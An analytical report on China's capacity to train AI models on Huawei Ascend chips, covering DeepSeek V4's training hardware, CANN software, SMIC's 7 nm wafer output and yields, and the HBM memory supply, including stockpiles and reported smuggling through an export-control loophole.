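Companies rarely announce failed runs, so reports of successful ones understate the computing needed to develop a model. A developer that abandons one full-length run for every run it finishes uses twice as much computing per model as its technical report suggests. Nobody outside these companies knows how common such failures are on Ascend chips, or how much more common they are than on Nvidia chips.

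### What trained DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. Accounts of the chips it used conflict:

- The V4 technical report mentions that DeepSeek verified its method of expert parallelism on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026). A developer can test such a method without training the whole model that way.
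- Huawei said that DeepSeek had used its chips for part of Flash's training. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips.
- Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascends to train the model, without limiting this to Flash.
- Shen's article on Meituan says that V4-Pro relied on domestic chips only for inference.
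- An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite the export controls. It is unclear how the official knew.

DeepSeek probably pre-trained Pro on Nvidia chips and used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the work on Flash, the smaller model. Huawei had a strong incentive to claim as large a role as it could, but it claimed only part of Flash's training.

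In June 2026 a group that included Huawei said it had post-trained Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training refines a model's behaviour after pre-training and usually takes far less computing, so the result is better evidence about memory and software than about very large clusters. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reported the same work but still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

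There is much less doubt about inference, since DeepSeek already serves V4.1 Flash to users on the 950DT.

### CANN and CUDA

Software is a large part of why training on Ascend is difficult. CANN is the layer between an AI program and an Ascend chip, like CUDA for Nvidia's chips. Yu lists its main parts: a runtime that issues work to the chip, a library of ready-made operations, a compiler that arranges those operations for a whole model, and HCCL for communication between chips. An adapter connects CANN to PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to write their models.

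A model that uses only standard PyTorch operations may need few changes to run on an Ascend. But developers of large models also write their own kernels, small programs that carry out one operation as fast as the chip allows, and a kernel written for Nvidia's hardware does not run on an Ascend. The Ascend has one unit for multiplying matrices, another for simpler steps and a third for moving data between memories, so engineers have to decide again how to divide the data and which unit handles each step. The matrix unit works on blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so the Pangu team made the dimensions of its matrices multiples of 256 to keep the unit full after the matrices were divided among chips.

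The tools around the kernels need porting as well, and many developers found CANN unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to convert their training code and keep it running. Huawei could hardly do this for every customer.

The Ascend 950 should make some of this work easier. On earlier Ascends, code for the simpler steps handles whole blocks of numbers at once, so programmers have to gather the data into blocks first. The 950 also supports CUDA's style, in which a programmer writes instructions for one thread and the chip runs many threads on different data. This suits irregular jobs such as sorting tokens by expert or fetching scattered entries from memory. CUDA code for those jobs should need less rewriting, but programmers still have to adapt the matrix kernels, which do most of the arithmetic, to Huawei's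 own units. The large training runs whose chips are known all used earlier Ascends, so the benefit for training is unproven.

Epoch AI argues that the export controls could help Huawei's CANN software mature. Nvidia improved CUDA partly because leading AI companies pushed its chips to their limits and exposed weak points. Chinese laboratories that can't get enough Nvidia chips now have a reason to do the same for Huawei. They may also share more than their American competitors, since many publish their models and code.

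There are signs of this already. DeepSeek has given other companies the inference software it developed for Ascend, and Chi and Xu report that Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. The gains in utilisation at Huawei and Meituan also came largely from finding and removing bottlenecks.

But the effort is spread across several systems. Huawei's Pangu team used a version of Megatron, a training framework that began at Nvidia, while China Telecom used Huawei's separate MindSpore framework, so improvements for one do not automatically reach the other. Developers would also feel less pressure to use CANN if the US let more Nvidia chips into China, because they still prefer Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI thinks the process is at an early stage and that CANN is still years behind CUDA.

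If better software raised MFU from 30 to 50 per cent, the chips China already has would do two-thirds more work. A developer with 40 or 200 times too little compute for a frontier run would still need many more chips.

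## Logic chip production: wafers, die size and yield

Huawei's stock of foreign-made logic dies is running out, so it increasingly depends on SMIC for the dies in new Ascend chips. SMIC doesn't publish how many it makes. Analysts estimate the number by multiplying four inputs:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield × share of wafers used for AI chips

A wafer is a disc of silicon, here 12 inches (300 mm) across, on which a factory makes many dies at once. The number of dies per wafer is the best-known input, because anyone can open a finished chip and measure its dies. SMIC also reports its total capacity, which AnySilicon puts at 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, or about 490,000 12-inch wafers.

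SMIC uses most of its capacity to make older kinds of chips, and it doesn't disclose how much can make 7 nm chips. Analysts have to estimate that figure, the yield, and the share of wafers used for AI chips. If each estimate is 50 per cent too high, the calculated number of AI chips will be about 3.4 times the true number, because the three estimates are multiplied together.

### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

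Lithography machines shine light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit's pattern. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, short enough to print very fine lines in one exposure. SMIC has only deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nm light. In one exposure, they can print parallel lines no closer than about 80 nm apart, but a 7 nm-class chip has lines less than half that far apart.

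SMIC therefore has to pattern its finest layers in several stages. It prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, so the spacing halves. Doing this twice reduces the spacing to a quarter of the original. Further exposures then cut the lines to the right lengths.

SMIC makes advanced chips mainly on two 7 nm-class processes, N+2 and its successor N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, made on N+3. The transistors' fins (the thin ridges that carry current) are about 32 nm apart and the wires in the lowest layer 32.5 nm apart, which takes quadruple patterning. The wires in the next two layers are 38 and 40 nm apart and need double patterning. TSMC's N6 process packs transistors almost as densely, but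 the wires in its lowest layers are about 40 nm apart and don't need quadruple patterning.

The additional stages have three costs:

- Each wafer occupies the machines for longer, so a factory with the same equipment finishes fewer wafers a month.
- Each wafer costs more, because it needs more masks, materials and machine time.
- More dies fail, because each stage can add defects and each pattern has to line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. If every step left 99.9 per cent of dies undamaged, 100 extra steps would ruin almost 10 per cent of them.

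SMIC has still made progress on density. A basic circuit cell takes up 18 per cent less area on N+3 than on N+2, based on the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner give. They measure N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's old N6 process. But Nvidia's Rubin uses TSMC's N3P, which Epoch AI puts at 224 million, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors in the same area. The next step, N+4, should increase density by only about 20 per cent, and Ahmad and Wagner expect it to be harder than N+3 was.

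*The Chip Insider*, a commentary from the chip teardown firm TechInsights, says SMIC's N+3 process leaves it six years behind the leaders, up from four in 2023. By that measure, SMIC is falling further behind even as its own process improves.

Density is also a poor guide to efficiency. In Ahmad and Wagner's comparison, one of Apple's small low-power cores is 20 per cent faster than the Kirin 9030's largest core at integer calculations and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5. Some of that difference comes from Apple's better core design. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) also reports that the chips are denser but still trail in efficiency.

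### Why large dies are expensive

If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies with no defect is

Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, a phone processor of 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70 per cent of its dies work. Then D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 137, or 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, which is about one for every 384 square millimetres. The table applies that density to larger dies.

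| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

The Ascend 950 and 910C both need two dies, but the 950's are smaller. On these figures, one wafer provides enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Each 950 has about a third less BF16 throughput than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power in total.

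These yields are illustrative, because the 70 per cent is an assumption. Real defects also tend to cluster, so more large dies escape them than the formula predicts. Murphy's model, a common alternative that allows for clustering, gives a yield of 22 per cent for the 910C's die when fitted to the same starting point. Huawei can also switch off the damaged cores on some defective dies and sell them as a lesser version of the chip, as it does with the 950.

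### Published estimates of SMIC's yield

Few estimates of SMIC's actual yield have been published, and none comes from SMIC. In 2025 Morgan Stanley expected the yield on SMIC's AI chips to reach 30 per cent by the end of the year, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. Tom's Hardware gives a yield of only 20 per cent in an article on the 2026 plans of Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. That figure excludes defect-free dies that miss their target speed or voltage, some of which could still become cheaper products.

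Dolphin Research's *SMIC* (2026), a note for investors, attributes SMIC's weaker gross margin of 19.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 mainly to low yield on its 7 nm-class process.

If Morgan Stanley's 30 per cent yield figure is right for a 665-square-millimetre die, the formula implies a yield of 48 per cent for a die the size of the 950's on the same production line. But the 950 probably isn't made on the same line. Epoch AI says Huawei's new dies use N+3, and TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, has described the older N+2 as China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process. The smaller die may therefore only have offset the lower yield of a less mature process. Nobody has published a yield for the 950.

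### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

For two years, the number of Ascend chips on the market was a poor measure of how many SMIC could make, because TSMC had made many of the dies. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei couldn't order from TSMC under the 2020 sanctions, so it gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which presented them to TSMC as its own. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, after discovering that the die it had been making was part of Huawei's Ascend 910 series.

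The researcher Lennart Heim, like McGuire, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies, according to the South China Morning Post. In their article on the CloudMatrix, Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. They put the total price at about $500 million, which works out to roughly $170 per die.

The US Commerce Department investigated, and sources told Reuters in 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because the rules allow fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. The government had not yet taken official action, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*.

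*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These chips contain between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies in total. Even if one in five packages failed during assembly, Huawei would have needed fewer than 2.8 million dies. TSMC's dies alone could have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years, so the growth in shipments doesn't show that SMIC's output was growing.

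SMIC was making Ascend dies too. Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had memory for. But the CloudMatrix article of April 2025 reported that every 910B and 910C obtained by the US government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. If SMIC had made large numbers of dies by then, few had gone into chips that outsiders could buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stock in 2026, so output from 2027 should be much better evidence of what SMIC can do.

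The US has since tried to block this route. Its new rules bar chip factories from relying on a customer's stated specifications to judge a design's performance, and TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers while they prove that their chips comply (Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). In 2025 Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting its network switch chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. If the rules force Huawei to make these chips at SMIC, they will compete with Ascends for wafers.

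### Advanced capacity in 2026

Estimates of how many 7 nm-class wafers China can make differ by a factor of two or more. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate for SMIC of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a February 2026 Nikkei report that the whole country was making fewer than 20,000 a month.

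The two figures measure slightly different things, since a factory's output can be lower than its capacity. But James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so idle machines are unlikely to explain most of the difference unless the advanced lines run much less than the rest.

The bank UBS estimates that China can make 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month on all processes at 28 nm and below, which gives the lower figure some support. Tom's Hardware concludes that the 7 nm share must be considerably smaller. A figure closer to 20,000 than 60,000 seems more likely for early 2026, though SMIC has probably added capacity since.

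Other companies are trying to make 7 nm chips as well:

- Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips and may reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to it on the government's orders, Ahmad and Wagner report.
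- The Financial Times reported in 2025 that one factory dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more in 2026. Fully equipped, the three could together make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time, according to TrendForce (2025).
- PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, two firms linked to Huawei, are building pilot lines, some of them for processes more advanced than 10 nm, Tom's Hardware reports.

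Huawei denies planning its own chip factory. It also denies a claim, repeated in *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), that it operates 11 factories through state-owned front companies. The Huawei-linked factories don't seem to have produced 7 nm chips in quantity yet. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class foundry.

The table shows how this uncertainty affects estimates for the Ascend 950. The low case uses Nikkei's capacity figure and the yield reported for Cambricon. The high case uses the 2026 capacity figure from Patel and colleagues and the 48 per cent yield derived from Morgan Stanley's figure. The shares of wafer capacity assigned to the chip are guesses. For comparison, Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascends, which is about a third of Nikkei's total.

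| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-class wafers a month | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Share used for Ascends | one-third | one-half |
| Yield | 20% | 48% |
| Working dies a year | 2.3 million | 25 million |
| Enough for this many 950s | 1.1 million | 12 million |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026. If a fifth of packages fail in assembly, Huawei would need 2.7 million dies, slightly more than the low case and a small fraction of the high case. Logic production is therefore probably not Huawei's main constraint in 2026. Both Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues think HBM is the tighter limit.

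### How fast output can grow

Patel and colleagues argue that production could grow rapidly. They calculate that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". They must mean per year, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million of the 910C's dies, including defective ones. At a 30 per cent yield, 20,000 wafers a month would supply almost six million working dies a year, which is still several times what Huawei has needed so far.

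SMIC could reach that level partly by reassigning wafers from phone processors to AI chips. It has used much of its advanced capacity for phone processors, whose small dies yield better and make more commercial sense. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi can have their processors made at TSMC, so Huawei could make fewer of its own without leaving China short of phones. Raising yield would also help, since going from 20 to 40 per cent would double the number of working dies without any new machines.

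China has also kept acquiring chipmaking equipment. Patel and colleagues say SMIC stockpiled machines before each round of controls, and that Japan and the Netherlands often matched American restrictions six months late or not at all. ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that China could still buy when they wrote, can make 7 nm-class chips. They estimate that Huawei alone spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some machines reached China illegally. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over illegal exports to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026).

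Nikkei's sources said China wants 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. UBS had heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, according to Improve the News. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) finds that yields could be reasonable and volumes large if SMIC doubles its capacity and Huawei combines smaller dies with advanced packaging.

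These targets look very optimistic given SMIC's recent expansion. TrendForce reports that SMIC's total capacity grew by 111,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month during 2025, or about 49,000 12-inch wafers across all its processes. In the first half of 2026 it added about 17,000 more. At that 2026 pace, going from 20,000 advanced wafers a month to 100,000 would take about 28 months, even if SMIC built nothing else. SMIC also planned to keep its 2026 capital spending close to the $8.1 billion it spent in 2025. To meet the first target on time, China would need large contributions from Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked factories, or would have to convert older lines.

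Huawei also has to share SMIC's output with other chipmakers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call this limited capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design ability. SMIC has been raising its prices, as one would expect if demand for its wafers exceeds supply. New factories for older processes do little to relieve this shortage. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) finds that Chinese foundries have become profitable at mature processes but still have gaps in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced chips.

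A wafer from SMIC also provides much less computing power than one from TSMC. At the 35 per cent yield from the illustration, a wafer of 950s provides about 13 H100-equivalents in FP8. If Rubin's two dies measure about 800 square millimetres each and 60 per cent of them work, a TSMC wafer of Rubin dies provides about 170 H100-equivalents. On those assumptions, 100,000 SMIC wafers a month would match the FP8 computing power of fewer than 8,000 TSMC wafers.

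## Memory supply

Every Ascend chip needs memory as well as logic dies, and Huawei has found the memory harder to get. Three foreign companies make nearly all the world's HBM. South Korea's SK Hynix took 50 per cent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and the American firm Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research figures quoted in *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战* (李, 2026). American rules bar all three from selling HBM to China. Huawei has managed with stockpiled foreign HBM, smuggled HBM, a small amount of Chinese HBM and slower kinds of memory.

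### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM stores data in the same kind of cells as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. The difference is in the assembly. Manufacturers stack eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe the steps that this adds:

1. The factory etches holes into the DRAM wafer and fills them with metal. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power between the layers.
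2. It glues the wafer to a carrier and grinds it down to a few tens of micrometres, which exposes the buried ends of the vias.
3. It adds tiny bumps of solder to both sides and cuts the wafer into dies.
4. A bonding machine stacks the dies, lining up each one to within a few micrometres or less.

The vias take up space. SK Hynix's HBM3 holds only a little over half as many bits per square millimetre as its ordinary DDR4, so a factory that switches a wafer to HBM gives up almost half the storage it could have sold.

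One bad bond can ruin a stack. If 99 per cent of bonds succeed, 92 per cent of eight-die stacks and 89 per cent of twelve-die stacks survive. A newcomer whose bonds succeed 95 per cent of the time would get only 66 and 54 per cent respectively. Slight unevenness that is harmless in one layer can also add up in a tall stack.

Patel and colleagues think the dies cause even more losses than the stacking. DRAM has to keep rewriting its contents, which takes a lot of power, and the vias must deliver that power to the top of the stack. The stack also traps heat, which DRAM tolerates badly. Even the established makers get much lower yields on HBM than on ordinary memory, and they keep making the stacks taller. ServeTheHome reports that SK Hynix had to roughly halve the thickness of the dies, the gaps between them and the spacing of the bumps to fit 16 dies into the height of a 12-die stack.

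China's largest memory maker, CXMT, already produces ordinary DRAM on a large scale. It took 10 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4 per cent a year earlier. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT could process about 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025 but had not yet installed the tools to convert its lines to HBM.

Export controls slow this conversion but leave gaps. Epoch AI lists the machines that fill the vias as controlled, but the controls on etching the vias cover the American supplier Lam Research and not Japan's Tokyo Electron, and most thinning and bonding equipment faces few or no controls. CXMT also stockpiled tools in 2024, and Patel and colleagues think it can manage with older, slower bonding machines. It still has to learn to get good yields, which it can only do by making a lot of stacks.

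### The foreign stockpile

The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. The rules also cover HBM that foreign companies make with American technology (すまほん!!, *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計*, 2026), so they apply to the Korean makers too.

Press reports gave Chinese buyers months of warning that restrictions were coming. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung alone supplied 11.4 million HBM stacks, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to about 13 million. Samsung had spare HBM because it had failed to win over the main Western AI chip designers.

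The number of chips this can support is

finished chips = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

A 910C takes eight stacks of 16 GB, so 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million chips if no package failed. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of packages fail and that their memory is lost. Each working 910C would then use up ten stacks on average, and each 910B, which has half the memory, would use up five. The table applies these rates to Epoch AI's production figures.

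| | Stacks of 16 GB (million) |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks that reached China before the deadline | 13.0 |
| Share of other Chinese companies (20%) | −2.6 |
| 300,000 910Bs, late 2024 and 2025 | −1.5 |
| 610,000 910Cs, late 2024 and 2025 | −6.1 |
| Smuggled memory used in 2025 | +1.5 |
| Left for 2026 | 4.3 |

The 4.3 million stacks are enough for 430,000 910Cs. Without the smuggled memory, the figure would be 280,000.

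Even the lower estimate is uncertain, because it is a small difference between large numbers. If other Chinese companies took 30 per cent of the stockpile instead of 20, or if 30 per cent of packages failed, the stock left for 2026 would support only about 150,000 chips, not counting any smuggling.

### Chinese and smuggled HBM

In August 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected CXMT's capacity for making vias to match Micron's by the end of the year. SemiAnalysis has since estimated that CXMT was starting only 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, about 2 per cent of its DRAM capacity. Epoch AI uses this estimate and SemiAnalysis's figure of 30,000 a month for 2026.

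Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 a month only at the end of 2026, and that it takes five months to get from a new wafer to a finished accelerator. Chips finished in 2026 therefore contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026, so multiplying 30,000 by twelve would greatly overstate the year's supply. Together, these assumptions cut the estimate of Ascends with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

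Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. XMC, a smaller maker in Wuhan, was still producing at research scale in August 2025, and Epoch AI assumes its output is a tenth of CXMT's. This would be enough HBM for 240,000 of the 96 GB Ascend 950DTs, which each use four 24 GB stacks.

A rough calculation suggests that the estimate of 240,000 chips implies a low yield. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a die for such a stack would measure 150 square millimetres, and a wafer would hold enough dies for about 52 stacks, which would supply 13 chips. If CXMT expanded steadily, it started around 100,000 HBM wafers in the relevant twelve months, and Huawei's share, including XMC, was equivalent to about 85,000. The estimate therefore amounts to fewer than three chips per wafer, with nearly four-fifths of the potential output lost to faulty dies, stacks and packages.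 That loss seems reasonable for a company new to HBM, but if CXMT has learned faster, 240,000 is too low.

The estimate for smuggled memory is weaker, and Epoch AI calls it "highly speculative". SemiAnalysis has accused CoAsia and Faraday of supplying HBM to China attached to chips that didn't work. Epoch AI treats any revenue above the two companies' usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converts that revenue to memory at $15 per gigabyte and assigns 80 per cent of the memory to Huawei. This gives Huawei enough for 80,000 950DTs in 2026. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that this route had closed, because the companies' revenue had returned to normal.

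### The 2026 allocation

Adding the 950PR, which doesn't use standard HBM, brings Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 to 1.5 million chips. The table's last column shows the number of chips multiplied by the memory bandwidth of each.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | Share of chips | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 50% | 31% |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 29% | 36% |
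| 950DT | 240,000 | CXMT and XMC | 16% | 25% |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggling in 2026 | 5% | 8% |

About two-thirds of the chips with standard HBM contain foreign memory. Huawei can't use its stockpiled memory in its new chip, the 950DT, because the stockpile is largely 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation. These stacks are too slow, and the chip has room for only four, which would provide too little memory.

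Huawei describes the memory on both versions of the 950 as its own HBM. It calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT's HiZQ 2.0, and presents HiBL as a cheaper alternative to HBM3E and HBM4E. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones. HiBL has half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory at the same capacity, and in a picture said to show the 950PR, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT was also making plenty of LPDDR when production began. Epoch AI doesn't rule out a custom design between LPDDR and HBM.

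The largest number in the table comes from a reported shipping plan, not an estimate of memory supply. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the 950PR, and Epoch AI adopted the figure after judging that CXMT could supply the memory. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is some support, but both outlets may have been reporting the same internal plan, and Huawei could fall behind it.

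There is also reason to doubt that Chinese factories supplied all the HBM for 240,000 950DTs. The chip's four stacks deliver 4 terabytes per second, or 1 terabyte per second each, which matches the HBM3E in Nvidia's Blackwell. Yet CXMT had only begun small-scale production of HBM3E by September 2026, and other Chinese chip designers were still testing it, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). In late November, Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume. Unless Huawei's design gets this speed from slower dies, some of the 240,000 chips probably contain foreign memory or haven't been made.

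### The forecast of 300,000 chips

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected much lower production. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that China would make fewer Ascends than in 2025 unless it smuggled in more HBM. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascends with unlimited HBM.

Epoch AI's estimate is five times this forecast, but the two have similar figures for how many chips Chinese HBM can support. Almost all the difference comes from chips with other memory: 750,000 with HiBL, 430,000 with what remained of the stockpile and 80,000 with newly smuggled stacks.

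Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR and GDDR (the memory used in graphics cards) as unsuitable for leading models or large-scale inference. That is largely right for a chip that has to handle every workload. But later the same month, Huawei announced a separate chip for prefill, where slow memory has little effect on performance, which let the company save its HBM for the 950DT.

The change only partly relieves the shortage. In decode, which is usually limited by memory bandwidth, it takes two and a half 950PRs to replace one 950DT. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is therefore well suited to prefill but poorly suited to decode, and an operator short of 950DTs can't cheaply substitute 950PRs.

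The stockpile also seems to have lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected when they predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM around the end of 2025. Huawei, however, may have overestimated how much HBM it would have. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei intended to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. At ten stacks per working chip, that would have taken 6 million stacks, well above the 4.3 million in Epoch AI's account.

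### Shortage and smuggling in autumn 2026

Reuters reported on 10 September 2026 that Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers had sharply raised their prices because of the cost of HBM. Three people familiar with the matter said the companies had relied increasingly on grey-market HBM since the controls, and that it typically cost several times what buyers outside China paid. HBM was also scarce worldwide by then, which raised its price for everyone.

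Huawei told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026). The article summarises *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, which The Information published at the start of November. Such requests are what we would expect if Huawei had enough logic dies but too little HBM. The problem could soon get worse, because Huawei has moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and plans to give the 960 generation twice the 950's memory capacity. The same amount of HBM would supply half as many chips.

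Smugglers exploit a gap in the export rules, which ban sales of HBM on its own but restrict packages containing a processor according to the processor's performance. One smuggler has packaging firms attach Korean HBM to processors too weak for any data center, and workshops in China then remove it. Many stacks crack or warp in the process, so China receives fewer usable stacks than the smugglers buy. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM*, published on 3 November, gives the same account of the loophole.

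A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a 24 GB stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, more than 40 per cent of the roughly $37,000 Huawei was asking for the finished card in September.

This price is also a problem for Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the broker's figure for 2025 but is only 9 per cent of the current price. If the average price in 2026 was $60 per gigabyte, the revenue used in the estimate would cover 20,000 chips, instead of 80,000 at $15. But the estimate could also be too low, because it misses any smuggler who doesn't sell through the two companies whose accounts Epoch AI tracks.

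Nobody has published reliable figures for how much memory is smuggled. The Information said the full extent was unclear, and TechRadar, which Stan quotes, noted that the evidence came largely from anonymous dealers, with no shipment figures or seizures to support it. Samsung and SK Hynix said they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. Still, Reuters and The Information both describe a large grey market, though rising prices suggest that its supply falls well short of demand.

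### Huawei's own memory

Huawei has not said where or how HiBL and HiZQ are made, Reuters noted. One possible source is Huawei's own supply chain, in which XMC makes the HBM wafers and another Chinese company, SJSemi, packages them. Another is CXMT, which Epoch AI assumes supplies most Chinese HBM. HiBL and HiZQ could also contain Korean dies despite their Huawei branding. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 950DT, Huawei's newest chip, is Chinese until someone takes one apart and publishes the findings.

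Huawei is designing its own memory. The draft programme for ISSCC 2027, a chip-design conference in February, is dated 23 November 2026 and lists a Huawei paper on a custom HBM with 4,096 data lines, built-in memory controllers and five bonded wafers. According to すまほん!!, the current HBM4 standard has 2,048 data lines. Bandwidth is the number of lines multiplied by the speed of each, so Huawei's design could match HBM4 with lines running at half the speed, which would suit Huawei because its suppliers make slower memory.

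The manufacturing method, hybrid bonding, is ambitious. It joins copper pads directly, without solder bumps. SK Hynix is reportedly keeping bumps even for its 16-die HBM4 and leaving hybrid bonding for later generations, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). Huawei has a reason to move earlier, since wafer-bonding machines are outside the export controls, according to Epoch AI.

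But Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them, so it can't discard bad dies before stacking. If 80 per cent of the dies on each wafer work, only 33 per cent of five-layer stacks will have five working dies, even with perfect bonding. Five layers may also hold less data than the eight or twelve in a conventional stack.

李 writes that ISSCC accepts only designs their makers have built and measured in silicon, so Huawei's memory exists at least as a working sample. Huawei has not disclosed the memory's performance, and TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that the Bloomberg report did not establish how close it is to commercial production.

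## From chip counts to effective compute, China against the United States

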